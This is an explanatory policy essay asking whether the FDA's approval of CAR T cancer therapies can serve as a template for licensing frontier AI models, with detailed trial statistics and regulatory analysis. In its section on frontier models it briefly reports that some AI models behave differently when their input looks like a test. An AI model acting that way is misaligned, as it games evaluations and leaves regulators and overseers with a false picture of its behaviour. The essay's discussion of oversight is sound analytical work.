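# FDA approval of CAR T therapies as a precedent for licensing frontier AI models

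## What CAR T products are and how the first ones were licensed

CAR T therapy treats cancer with the patient's own immune cells. A laboratory takes the patient's T cells (white blood cells that kill infected and abnormal cells), gives them a gene for a receptor that binds to the cancer, and returns them for a doctor to infuse, usually once. CAR stands for chimeric antigen receptor, and "chimeric" means that the receptor combines pieces of several natural proteins. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines companies may sell in the US, licensed the first CAR T product, Kymriah, on 30 August 2017. It was the first therapy based on gene transfer to win US approval, according to BioPharm International's *FDA Approves Novartis’ CAR-T Drug, First Gene Therapy Approval in US* (2017). Six more CAR T products have followed, all for blood cancers.

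The FDA granted these licences even though nobody could predict how far a given patient's cells would multiply or how long they would survive. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, also release products whose behaviour they cannot fully specify beforehand. Anyone who wants a government to license those models has to explain how a regulator could reach a decision under that uncertainty, and the CAR T approvals are an example of a regulator doing so.

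### Making a dose

Every dose is manufactured separately for one patient. Lu (2017), who chaired the FDA's review of Kymriah, outlines the process in *Summary Basis for Regulatory Action*. A collection centre passes the patient's blood through a machine that keeps white cells and returns the rest. The cells go to a plant run by the manufacturer, Novartis, where staff check the mix of cells and choose between two methods of separating out the T cells. They add tiny beads that carry antibodies, which make the T cells divide. They then add the vector, a virus derived from HIV and engineered to carry the receptor gene without being able to reproduce. The vector inserts the gene into the cell's own DNA, so all of that cell's descendants inherit it.

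The altered cells multiply in culture until there are enough of them. Staff wash out the beads and other residue, freeze the cells at −120 °C or below, and ship them to the hospital in liquid nitrogen vapour. A computer system tracks the cells from collection to infusion, because the product is useless and possibly dangerous to anyone but the person it came from.

The outer part of Kymriah's receptor is a fragment of mouse antibody that sticks to CD19, a protein on the surface of B cells. B cells are the white blood cells that produce antibodies, and they turn cancerous in the leukaemias and lymphomas that Kymriah treats. When the outer part sticks to CD19, two signalling pieces inside the T cell make it kill the B cell and divide. Healthy B cells carry CD19 too, so the treatment destroys them along with the cancer. Patients can live without B cells, but Lu notes that those who respond to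 treatment need infusions of replacement antibodies.

Two to fourteen days before the infusion, the patient finishes a short course of chemotherapy to clear out existing white blood cells and make room for the new ones. The cells are infused once and then multiply, which no conventional drug does. In patients who went into remission, the number of Kymriah cells in the blood rose sharply, peaked around day ten and then fell slowly.

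Doctors call CAR T therapy a living drug because it consists of living cells. The amount of an ordinary medicine in the body falls at a rate its manufacturer has measured, and doctors control it by adjusting the dose. A CAR T infusion sets only the starting number of cells, and the patient's body and cancer determine how that number changes. The cells can also last for at least ten years, as physicians at the University of Pennsylvania, where the therapy behind Kymriah began, found in two of their first patients.

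### What nobody knows before the infusion

Some of the uncertainty comes from the raw material, the patient's own T cells. These vary between patients in number, health and how readily they take up the gene, and the patients have usually already had a lot of chemotherapy. The licence allows for this variation. For a patient of up to 50 kg, the approved dose of Kymriah ranges from 0.2 to 5 million receptor-carrying cells per kilogram of body weight, a 25-fold range, and few drug labels allow one nearly as wide. Manufacturing still sometimes failed. In the trial that supported approval, Lu counts 7 failures among 78 lots, about 9%, in which the plant either abandoned the run or produced cells that did not meet the specification.

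The cells' growth inside the body varies too, and the FDA's reviewers could explain only part of the variation. The cells reached higher levels in patients who had more cancer to stimulate them. Levels were also 1.5 to 2 times as high in children under ten as in adults, but the reviewers thought the group was too small and the measurements too scattered to be sure that age was the reason. Eighteen of the patients in remission had received tocilizumab, a drug for the most common dangerous side effect, and their peak levels were nearly three times as high as in patients who had not taken it. Fast-growing cells had probably made these patients ill enough to need the drug. None of this would let a doctor predict how a given bag of cells would grow in the patient about to receive it.

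That side effect is cytokine release syndrome, an inflammatory reaction that the multiplying cells set off. It ranges from something like flu to the failure of several organs. By Lu's account it contributed to the deaths of two of the 68 patients who received Kymriah in the trial. (The trade outlet CGTLive, reporting on the day of approval, wrote that there had been no such deaths. The FDA review describes both cases, so its count is the better one.)

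The last unknown was whether the therapy could cause cancer years later. The vector inserts its gene at uncontrolled sites in the T cell's DNA, and if the gene lands beside one that controls growth, the T cell could in principle become cancerous. Novartis mapped the insertion sites in cells from 14 donors and found no cluster near genes of concern. Nobody ran the long animal studies that test whether a conventional drug causes cancer, or the usual tests for DNA damage and reproductive harm. The animal studies would probably have shown little, because a mouse that tolerates human T cells does not live long enough to reveal much about a child's risk at thirty. The FDA licensed Kymriah before the cancer risk was known and ordered Novartis to study it in patients afterwards.

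### The application and the two kinds of approval

To sell a biological product in the United States, a company files a biologics license application (BLA), which contains its trial results, its laboratory and animal studies, a full account of how it makes and tests the product, and a proposed label. FDA staff analyse the data and inspect the factories and some of the trial sites. Any licence covers that product, made in those factories, for the use on the label.

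Regular approval, also called traditional approval, means the FDA finds the existing evidence of benefit sufficient. The company may still have to conduct safety studies, but the approval does not depend on a later trial to show that the product works.

Accelerated approval lets the FDA approve a treatment for a serious condition based on a surrogate endpoint. This is a measurement, such as tumour response, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients, such as longer life. The company must then confirm the benefit in a further trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the company fails to do so.

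### Kymriah, August 2017

Kymriah was first approved only for patients up to the age of 25 with B-cell acute lymphoblastic leukaemia that had resisted treatment or had come back at least twice. Lu writes that about 3,100 children and adolescents in the United States develop acute lymphoblastic leukaemia each year, and that 15 to 20% of those with the B-cell form relapse after a first remission. At most a few hundred a year therefore relapse once, and fewer relapse a second time. These patients had poor prospects, and their only potential cure was a transplant of blood stem cells, which normally required getting the leukaemia back into remission first.

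Novartis and the FDA began talking in April 2013. In March 2014 they settled the design of the main trial through a special protocol assessment, a procedure in which the agency and the company agree in advance on the trial design needed to support approval. The FDA thus accepted a single-arm trial, in which every participant gets the treatment, more than a year before the first patient enrolled in April 2015. In February 2016 the FDA named Kymriah a breakthrough therapy, which brings closer agency guidance during development. Novartis filed its application on 2 February 2017.

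On 12 July the FDA put the application before its Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts whose votes do not bind the agency. The panel voted 10 to 0 for approval (CGTLive, *FDA OKs Tisagenlecleucel in ALL as First Approved CAR T-Cell Therapy*, 2017). The FDA granted the licence on 30 August, almost five weeks before its deadline and less than seven months after the filing. Citeline's *Novartis CAR-T Therapy's Swift Approval Aided By REMS* credited the early decision partly to closer collaboration on reviews between the FDA's biologics centre and its new cancer centre.

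The FDA (2017) announced that it had "granted regular approval" based on one single-arm trial with 63 patients. The reviewers left five more patients out of the efficacy count because their cells came from a plant in Germany, and nobody had yet shown that the two plants' products matched. *Data from FDA Approval Summary* (Pazdur, Theoret and colleagues, 2023), written by the agency's own reviewers, gives the rate and durability of complete remission as the grounds for the decision. About four in five patients had gone into remission, with a median follow-up of under five months. The reviewers judged this to be "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, which is the ordinary legal standard for a drug rather than a lower one for desperate cases.

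The licence came with many conditions. The FDA (2017) authorised Novartis in the approval letter to make Kymriah at a single plant, in Morris Plains, New Jersey. Novartis must submit changes to the manufacturing, testing, packaging, label or facilities for the agency's written approval. It must report adverse reactions and serious manufacturing deviations, and its advertising may not go beyond the approved label. Only hospitals trained and certified under a safety programme called a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) may give the treatment. Novartis must also follow at least 1,000 patients for 15 years to look for second cancers. That safety study is the only one among the letter's postmarketing requirements (the studies and duties that the FDA legally imposes after approval), and the agency did not ask Novartis for further evidence that Kymriah works.

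Besides the right to sell its therapy, the letter gave Novartis a voucher for a faster review of another drug. Novartis could use the voucher or sell it to another company. Congress created these vouchers to reward work on rare childhood diseases.

### Yescarta, and why "accelerated" is the wrong word

Seven weeks later, on 18 October 2017, the FDA licensed a second product, Kite Pharma's Yescarta, for adults with large B-cell lymphoma who had already had at least two other treatments. The evidence again came from one single-arm trial, with 101 patients in the efficacy analysis, and the FDA (2017) again announced a "regular approval". As with Kymriah, the FDA required a REMS and a 15-year safety study, this time of at least 1,500 patients. It did not convene an advisory committee, telling Kite that its review had raised no concerns or controversial issues that would have benefited from one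 (FDA, 2017). By the second CAR T application, then, the agency was treating this kind of evidence as fairly routine.

The FDA gave Kymriah and Yescarta regular approval in 2017, though people often describe these decisions as accelerated approvals. The mistake is easy to make because both decisions came early, and Kymriah had breakthrough status while Yescarta had priority review. Those programmes affect how quickly the FDA reviews an application, whereas accelerated approval changes the evidence an approval is based on and the company's obligations afterwards. The trials also resembled those used for accelerated approval, with no control group and with tumour response as the main measure. Two older drugs for relapsed childhood leukaemia, clofarabine in 2004 and a form of vincristine in 2012, did receive accelerated approval.

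Some later uses of Kymriah and Yescarta also received accelerated approval. When Novartis asked to extend Kymriah to follicular lymphoma, a slower-growing cancer, the FDA (2022) approved the request under 21 CFR 601.41, the accelerated approval rule for biological products. The FDA also lists follicular lymphoma as an accelerated approval on its Yescarta page, and notes that continued approval may depend on confirmatory trials. One product can therefore hold regular and accelerated approval at the same time for different diseases, so its approval type has to be given separately for each use.

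Because of this distinction, the first two CAR T approvals are not a precedent for a provisional AI licence, under which the developer releases now and proves its case later. In 2017 the FDA decided that one small uncontrolled trial was enough to establish the benefit, and the conditions it imposed concerned safety and manufacturing. It might well decide differently today. *FDA to tighten approval requirements for CAR T-cell therapies* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports on an article in which senior FDA officials wrote that response rates from single-group trials had supported traditional approval in the past but would from now on generally be considered for accelerated approval.

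### The seven products

Those officials counted seven CAR T products with 18 approved uses in total, and noted that all seven original applications had relied on single-group trials with response rate as the main measure. The table gives each product's first approval, which in every case was for cancer that had come back or had resisted earlier treatment.

| Product | First approval | First use | Trial | Approval type |
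|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kymriah (tisagenlecleucel) | August 2017 | B-cell acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, up to age 25 | Single-arm | Regular |
| Yescarta (axicabtagene ciloleucel) | October 2017 | Large B-cell lymphoma, adults | Single-arm | Regular |
| Tecartus (brexucabtagene autoleucel) | July 2020 | Mantle cell lymphoma, adults | Single-arm | Accelerated; regular since April 2026 |
| Breyanzi (lisocabtagene maraleucel) | February 2021 | Large B-cell lymphoma, adults | Single-arm | Regular |
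| Abecma (idecabtagene vicleucel) | March 2021 | Multiple myeloma, adults | Single-arm | Regular |
| Carvykti (ciltacabtagene autoleucel) | February 2022 | Multiple myeloma, adults | Single-arm | Regular |
| Aucatzyl (obecabtagene autoleucel) | November 2024 | B-cell acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, adults | Single-arm | Regular |

Tecartus is the only CAR T product to enter the market through accelerated approval. It received full approval for mantle cell lymphoma on 2 April 2026, according to *Kite Tecartus (brexucabtagene autoleucel)* (2026) from the regulatory tracker The Front Room.

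FDA's *Approved Cellular and Gene Therapy Products* listed the same seven CAR T products at the end of August 2026. At least two more candidates were awaiting a decision. The FDA's target date for deciding on anito-cel, a treatment for multiple myeloma, is 23 December 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *Gilead acquires CAR T specialist Arcellx for $7.8bn*. Another candidate, from the biotech company Kyverna, would be the first CAR T therapy approved for an autoimmune disease rather than cancer. Kyverna was still waiting for the decision in mid-November, according to Waldron (2026), *Kyverna abandons next-gen autoimmune CAR-T once touted as follow-up to miv-cel*.

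### Frontier AI models

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability when it is released. It consists of a very large file of numbers, called parameters, which the developer sets by training. A computer repeatedly adjusts the parameters until the model predicts text well, then adjusts them further to favour highly scored answers and successful completion of tasks. No one writes down what the model will do when a user asks it for help with a chemistry problem or gives it access to a company's email account. Engineers can read every parameter but can work out the resulting behaviour only in fragments, so they rely on pre-release evaluation, which means giving the model a sample of requests and tasks and recording what happens. The sample is always tiny compared with what the public will try. Results vary with the wording of a request, the tools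 a user connects and the computing time the model gets. They can also differ between two runs of the same test, because models usually generate text partly at random. Reassuring results are the hardest to interpret, because a model that fails at something dangerous under one prompt may succeed under another that no tester thought of, and some models behave differently when their input looks like a test. Copies of a model are identical, unlike doses of Kymriah, so the variation comes from how people use them. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, that includes retraining it into something the developer never tested.

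## The argument from CAR T to AI licensing, and the conditions a licence depends on

Calls to license frontier AI models usually invoke the FDA in general rather than a particular product. Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, suggested in May 2026 that new models should reach the public only after a process had proved them safe, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, called for an FDA-style approval system in October, according to Shibu's *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026). An ordinary drug is a weak comparison, and CAR T therapy a closer one, because a chemist can write down an ordinary drug's exact structure and every tablet is alike.

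### Three senses of "precedent"

The CAR T approvals are not a legal precedent for licensing frontier AI models. Congress gave the FDA power over drugs, biological products, medical devices and some other goods, and a general-purpose AI model is none of these. The agency oversees AI in medical devices, according to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), but licensing frontier models would require a new statute. As of 4 December 2026, no federal law required anyone to evaluate a model's risks before release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a campaign group's proposal for such a law.

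A precedent can also prove that something is possible. The FDA has licensed seven CAR T therapies, which shows that a regulator can license a product even when nobody can specify its behaviour in advance. This does not settle whether a regulator could do the same for AI.

The third sense is a template, a set of procedures for an AI regulator to copy. It is the most demanding sense because the procedures have to work on a different product, in an industry without hospitals or patients.

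### The argument in steps

To use CAR T as a template, one has to argue roughly as follows:

1. The FDA licensed CAR T products that it could not fully specify.
2. The results were good enough to justify doing so.
3. The results were good because of identifiable features of the route: trials that the FDA could interpret, a duty to confirm the benefit, control of manufacturing, restricted use with monitoring, and patients who consented to the risk.
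4. Frontier AI has these features, or law could supply them.

Conclusion: a similar route is workable for frontier AI models.

The licensing history settles the first premise. Assessing the second requires long-term data on what happened to patients after approval.

The third premise is a causal claim and hard to test. The FDA never licensed a CAR T product without reviewing how the company made it, so nobody can compare products licensed with and without that review. One item on the list, the duty to confirm the benefit, already needs narrowing. The first approvals of Kymriah and Yescarta did not carry that duty, so it cannot explain how they turned out.

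The fourth premise needs evidence about AI companies and their tests. The words "or law could supply them" make it easy to accept too quickly, because legislators can require a company to monitor its product but can't guarantee that anyone will develop a reliable test.

The list of features may also be incomplete. In 2017 the FDA knew that Novartis existed and was running a trial, and it could stop the company from selling an unlicensed product. Nobody lists these conditions as features of the CAR T route because they hold for every drug, but a new AI regulator could not take any of them for granted. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines them in more detail than most advocates or critics of licensing do. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, has also written a history of the FDA's drug regulation.

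### Why testing and a veto work together

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before taking a further step, such as releasing a product, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take that step. Many rules have only one of these two parts. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report certain test results but did not make release depend on them. Other laws make market entry depend on a fee or a form but require no tests.

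The veto gives the regulator control over testing, because a company that cannot sell without permission has to run trials the regulator will accept. Novartis had good reason to agree the design of its Kymriah trial with the FDA in advance, since the FDA could have refused the licence if the trial was unsuitable. The regulator also usually demands more proof than the company would demand of itself, so the company does more research. Carpenter and Ezell point out that most of the cost of approval regulation comes from these experiments, and only a minor part from the agency's own decision.

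Repeated dealings with the agency add to the pressure. Drug companies earn more from new products than from old ones, partly because patents expire, and they need approval for each new product. A company with a good reputation at the agency can expect better odds of approval and a shorter wait. This incentive should carry over well to AI. Frontier developers replace their models within months, so a developer that misled the regulator about one model would soon need permission to release another. By contrast, the AI Now Institute observes that large technology companies can treat fines as a routine expense. It also finds that the FDA's power drops sharply once a drug is on the market.

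### The conditions that drugs meet

Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval regulation works for drugs because the drug industry meets a set of conditions that people seldom notice. They group the questions for AI under scope, observability and enforceability, and the table arranges the drug conditions under the same headings.

| Heading | Condition | How drug regulation meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A product the regulator can identify | The law defines what counts as a new drug or biological product |
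| Scope | Companies the regulator can identify | High costs and patents make developers visible, and one sponsor answers for each application |
| Observability | Tests that measure the risk | Regulators know most of the possible harms and can estimate how often they occur |
| Observability | Testing that outsiders can see | Companies register experimental drugs, and hospitals and statisticians take part in the trials |
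| Enforceability | Development and sale that are hard to hide | Insurers, doctors and drug enforcement agencies leave little room for unapproved products |

One further condition supports all the others: an industry with a manageable number of firms, surrounded by professions that do some of the policing.

The hardest scope problem for AI is deciding when an altered model counts as a new product, a question that manufacturing review also raises for CAR T. Carpenter and Ezell think policy or changes in the industry might remove the problems they raise, and they say they have not shown AI approval to be impossible. They also take no position on whether approval regulation has been good for medicine.

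### Harms that nobody has listed

Carpenter and Ezell think the measurement of risk may be the greatest obstacle. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft that preceded the joint paper, explains why with a simple model from insurance. Let N(t) be the number of harmful events up to time t, and let Yᵢ be the cost of event number i. The total harm is then

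X(t) = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N(t).

If harmful events occur at a steady average rate λ, and their severities are independent of that rate and of one another, the expected total harm over time t is λt times the average severity. For liver damage from a drug, λ can be estimated from trials and the likely severity of a case from a century of medical experience, but nobody has a good estimate of either number for a catastrophe caused by an AI model.

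In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described a kind of uncertainty in which people can name an event but cannot give it a probability. It is worse when nobody has thought of the event at all. Regulators may then assume that the worst harm on record is the worst that can happen. AI developers look for unforeseen harms by red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, but the testers mostly try what they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the financial stress tests before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

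CAR T therapy is a better guide to AI licensing than the typical drug in their account. They describe approval regulation as working with large samples and well-defined risks, but Kymriah had a small sample and its risks were only partly defined. Nobody knew how likely the inserted gene was to cause cancer, but the FDA could identify that harm in advance, so it could order a study to look for it. CAR T is evidence that a regulator can license a product tested on a small sample, even when the probability of an identified harm is unknown. It is much less useful as a guide to harms that nobody has thought to look for.

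The AI Now Institute doubts that FDA-style review can work on a general-purpose model, because nobody can list its uses in advance. It thinks the approach suits specific applications better, such as a hiring tool, where a reviewer can check whether the product does its job. A critic at the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) criticised the US government's recent model reviews, arguing that no one knows what would make a model safe enough to release.

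### Seeing a model while it is being built

The condition that frontier AI meets most easily is having few firms to license. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five American developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies its heaviest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number of such companies at about five to eight. A regulator could know each of them well. But if their fees funded its work, as drug companies' fees fund much of the FDA's review work, it would depend on a handful of payers. The AI Now Institute considers the FDA's arrangement a source of industry influence.

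It is easier to identify the companies than to find out what they are training. Carpenter and Ezell suggest monitoring computing power, because a frontier training run needs so much of it that the owner of the machines should notice. Epoch's figures for 2025 partly support this. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, so a law could require those firms to report large runs as a check on the AI companies. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab use machines owned by their parent companies, so there is no independent supplier to report their runs.

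Outsiders currently have only a rough picture of how much computing capacity AI developers have. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that developers rarely reveal exactly which chips they have. OpenAI is the only one of the five developers to have disclosed its capacity over time, which grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch estimates the others' capacity from spending, power use and analysts' reports, and its estimates can be very imprecise. It puts Google DeepMind's capacity at the end of 2025 between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on one widely used Nvidia chip.

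Satellite images help to find large data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that the 13 American sites in its public database held about 15% of the world's AI computing power when the database launched. Images can also reveal errors in what companies report. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares company announcements with the activity visible at sites in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates, and finds that they do not always match.

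But a photograph of a data centre does not show what its computers are doing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its computing power in 2025 about evenly between research and serving customers. A million H100-equivalents could support dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. To find large models from lesser-known developers, outside researchers have had to scan public leaderboards for high scores, a method described in Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*. That method finds a model only after someone has tested it and published the score, whereas the FDA knows about an experimental drug before the first American patient takes it.

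A regulator with legal powers would do much better than these researchers, who have none. It could demand chip inventories, electricity records and rental contracts, and check a declared training run against them. A regulator could therefore probably see large training runs by known American companies, but it would have more trouble seeing later modifications, which need far less computing power.

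A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused and harms nobody, but a thief could copy an unreleased AI model and use it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a regulator should have to approve some training runs before they start. Pressure to examine what happens inside the companies is also growing, because developers increasingly use existing models to build new ones. In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring developers to disclose how they do this (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

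### Seeing the tests

Drug trials are hard to hide because many people outside the company take part. Novartis could hardly have repeated its Kymriah trial in secret, with so few eligible children and so many hospitals involved. By contrast, an AI developer can run an evaluation overnight on its own computers without anyone else knowing. It could also run the test many times with different settings and report only the best result.

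Carpenter and Ezell outline several ways a regulator could be poorly informed. It may know the developer but see only some of the tests, or it may see all of them but the tests miss a dangerous behaviour. It may approve a model and never see a version that someone later modifies. In the worst case, it does not know that the developer exists.

AI developers currently disclose far less than a licensing decision would need. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores major developers out of 100 on how much they reveal. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the two are not strictly comparable because the 2025 edition added new questions and companies. The index's more useful finding is that companies tend to publish the results of risk evaluations but say too little about their methods. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how hard the testers tried.

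SB 53 requires disclosure, but analysts disagree about how well California can check what companies disclose. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say the law gives government bodies the power to verify what companies report, but add that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, which concedes much of the objection.

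Drug testing is visible partly because of the law, as Carpenter and Ezell note, so the secrecy of AI testing today does not prove that a licensing system would fail. A statute could require developers to register an evaluation before running it and to keep complete logs for inspectors. This kind of supervision can take a large staff. In banking, for example, American agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022, and regulators collect hundreds of indicators from each bank every quarter. Even the FDA has trouble getting companies to finish required studies after approval.

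### Doctors, insurers and their missing counterparts

Doctors and insurers help the FDA enforce its decisions. A doctor can decline to prescribe a licensed drug, and an insurer can refuse to pay for it. The AI Now Institute calls them a second line of defence in case the FDA's review was too lenient. They also make an unlicensed treatment hard to sell, because most patients want their insurance to cover it. CAR T therapy depends on hospital staff more than most drugs do.

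Anyone with an internet connection can use a frontier model without going through a professional. A company that buys AI may use it on people who had no say in the purchase, such as job applicants, so it has less reason than a doctor to protect them. The law could create some substitutes for doctors, such as cloud providers that refuse to host unlicensed models and insurers that refuse to cover businesses that use them. But those firms have commercial reasons to keep their customers, and no duty comparable to a doctor's duty to a patient. Carpenter estimates that the ties between regulators, laboratories and professions that support drug regulation would take decades to build in another field.

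### Enforcement across borders

In the early 1960s the FDA refused to approve thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that other countries had allowed and that caused severe birth defects. The refusal largely protected Americans because the drug had to pass through American companies and doctors to reach them. Americans can download a foreign open-weight model directly, which is why Carpenter and Ezell think agreement between countries matters far more for AI than for medicine. They add that developers and data centres may move to wherever complying with the rules costs least.

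American licensing alone could delay access to a dangerous capability only for about as long as foreign companies trail American ones. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the best open-weight model for cyber tasks in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which was six to seven months behind the best closed models. If that gap held, a US refusal to license a model with dangerous hacking skills would delay general access to such skills by about half a year, which could be enough time to fix a lot of vulnerable software. A US law could also forbid American businesses from offering the foreign model, but it would do little to stop a criminal from downloading it.

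The history of drug regulation gives some reason to hope that countries' AI standards would rise together. European countries long had weaker drug rules than the United States, and Carpenter and Ezell note that Europe moved towards the American standard. AI laws have begun to converge as well, but on milder measures such as disclosure, and they are far from agreeing to give regulators a veto. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same four measures, including a written safety framework, in American state laws and in rules abroad, while the most demanding state bills failed.

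### How the FDA acquired its powers

Carpenter and Ezell answer their own objections by arguing that regulators learn. The conditions they list took most of a century to develop, and American drug law did not at first let the government block a drug before it was sold. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, which followed newspaper exposés of dangerous patent medicines, let the government inspect drugs already on sale and remove them. A 1902 law had given it something closer to a power of approval over vaccines. The biologics licence that Novartis holds for Kymriah descends from that law, so CAR T belongs to the oldest branch of American approval regulation.

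The FDA gained its veto over new drugs in 1938, after a medicine called elixir sulfanilamide killed more than a hundred people, many of them children. Manufacturers now had to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. In 1962, after thalidomide, Congress also required proof of effectiveness.

The AI Now Institute tells this history as a series of scandals, each followed by a stronger law. Carpenter gives more weight to what happened between the scandals, when pharmacologists were learning to measure how poisonous a substance was and statisticians were improving the clinical trial. FDA staff who reviewed drugs for safety after 1938 also learned a great deal about whether the drugs worked, so much of the system for judging effectiveness existed before Congress required it. If stronger laws depend mainly on this kind of experience rather than on scandals, a government need not wait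 for an AI scandal, and a modest law passed now could prepare the way for a stricter one.

Some current AI laws fit that second description. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues present SB 53 as a way to collect evidence while the technology changes too fast to write detailed rules with confidence. The June 2026 US executive order on AI rejects the idea of an FDA for AI but sets up a government benchmark for dangerous cyber capability, which a mandatory regime would need, according to Just Security's *What Trump AI EO Got Right*. Carpenter adds that a regulator could learn something about evasion even from a simple registration requirement, because the number of unregistered models it discovers sets a minimum for the true number.

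Regulators can learn from experience only if the early failures are survivable. The elixir of 1937 harmed only the people who drank it. Carpenter and Ezell warn that the most severe AI harms may create conditions that are hard to escape, and they accept that such risks may call for strict rules from the start, but they say a regulator should not impose the harshest rule merely because someone can imagine the end of the world. Enforcing strict rules also requires tests. Pharmacologists already knew how to test drugs for toxicity when Congress demanded evidence of safety in 1938, but there is no equally established test for catastrophic risk from an AI model.

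## Evidence from trials without a control group

A control group is a set of patients in a trial who receive the standard treatment, a placebo or nothing, so that researchers can see what happens without the new treatment. Patients can improve for reasons other than the new treatment. Some diseases come and go, doctors give other drugs alongside the new one, and people who join trials tend to be fitter than people who don't. If researchers assign patients to the groups at random, these influences affect both groups about equally, and any large difference in outcome probably comes from the treatment.

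The effect of a treatment on a patient is the difference between the outcome with it and the outcome without it, and nobody can observe both. A control group supplies an average for the missing outcome. A single-arm trial takes that average from elsewhere, usually the records of earlier patients. This works if doctors know how the disease progresses without the treatment, if it almost never goes away by itself, and if the effect is so large and fast that errors in the comparison cannot explain it. For example, a placebo group isn't needed to show that a general anaesthetic works. The FDA's drug regulations allow comparisons with past patients in such cases, such as for certain cancers with high and predictable death rates. This is why Lu could describe the Kymriah trial as "adequate and well controlled" even though every patient in it was due to get Kymriah.

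Relapsed childhood leukaemia met these conditions fairly well. O'Leary's *BLA Clinical Review Memorandum*, written for the FDA, cites a study of nearly 2,000 children with relapsed acute lymphoblastic leukaemia. Among those who relapsed in the bone marrow alone, 24% were alive five years later, but the figure was only about 11% for those who relapsed within 18 months of diagnosis. Most candidates for Kymriah had relapsed at least twice, so their expected survival was worse. Drugs already on sale for such patients had produced some form of remission in 15 to 33% of them when given singly. Combinations of drugs produced remissions in about 40%, but these rarely lasted.

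### The Kymriah trial

Novartis ran the trial, called ELIANA, at 25 hospitals in North America, Europe, Japan and Australia. The main measure was the share of patients who went into remission within three months of the infusion. Doctors examined the bone marrow and spinal fluid at day 28, and a remission counted only if they found no sign of relapse at least four weeks later. A committee independent of the hospitals judged each case.

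Novartis also decided in advance that a remission rate of 20% or less would count as failure. The company hoped for 45%, and it planned to treat 76 patients, which would give the trial a better than 95% chance of success if the true rate was 45%.

Of the 63 patients in the FDA's analysis, 52 went into remission, or 82.5%. The 95% confidence interval, a range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from 70.9% to 91.0%. Statisticians call this an exact interval because they calculate it from the binomial distribution itself and not from a bell curve that approximates it. The lower limit is the value of p that solves

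Σ (k = 52 to 63) C(63, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁶³⁻ᵏ = 0.025,

where C(63, k) is the number of ways to pick k patients out of 63. In words, it is the true remission rate at which 52 or more remissions would turn up only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the rate at which 52 or fewer would be equally unlikely.

If the true remission rate were 20%, we would expect about 13 remissions among 63 patients, and the probability of 52 or more would be below one in a trillion trillion. But the trial's rules would also have counted 21 remissions among 66 patients (32%) as a success, a lower rate than O'Leary gives for combination chemotherapy. The comparison is convincing only because the effect was so large. Even if the true rate were 40%, the probability of 52 or more remissions would be below one in a hundred billion.

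O'Leary's basis for regular approval was the 40 complete remissions, or 63%, and sensitive tests that found no remaining leukaemia in the marrow of any patient who responded. She did not think the headline figure was the right basis because it also included 12 patients whose leukaemia had cleared but whose blood counts had not recovered, which leaves a patient exposed to infection and dependent on transfusions.

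### Patients who never got the infusion

A confidence interval accounts for chance in which patients took part, but not for patients who dropped out before anyone counted them. In ELIANA, 107 people signed consent forms, 88 enrolled, and 68 had received Kymriah when Novartis closed the data for analysis. *Review of advances in CAR-T therapies in malignant hematology* gives a median of 45 days between enrolment and infusion. In that time, some patients died, some became too ill, and for some the plant could not make a usable dose.

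O'Leary therefore ran the numbers again for all 78 patients whose cells the New Jersey plant had accepted, counting everyone who never got an infusion as a failure:

52/78 = (63/78) × (52/63) ≈ 81% × 82.5% ≈ 67%.

The interval for this figure runs from 55.1% to 76.9%, still far above 20%. A later analysis gave almost the same result. *Tisagenlecleucel in Children and Young Adults with B-Cell Lymphoblastic Leukemia* (2018) reports remission in 81% of 75 infused patients. Of the 92 patients enrolled by then, 17 were not infused, which *Chimeric Antigen Receptor-T-Cell Therapy for B-Cell Hematological Malignancies* attributes to seven deaths, seven production failures and three serious adverse events. Counting all 92 lowers the remission rate to about 66%.

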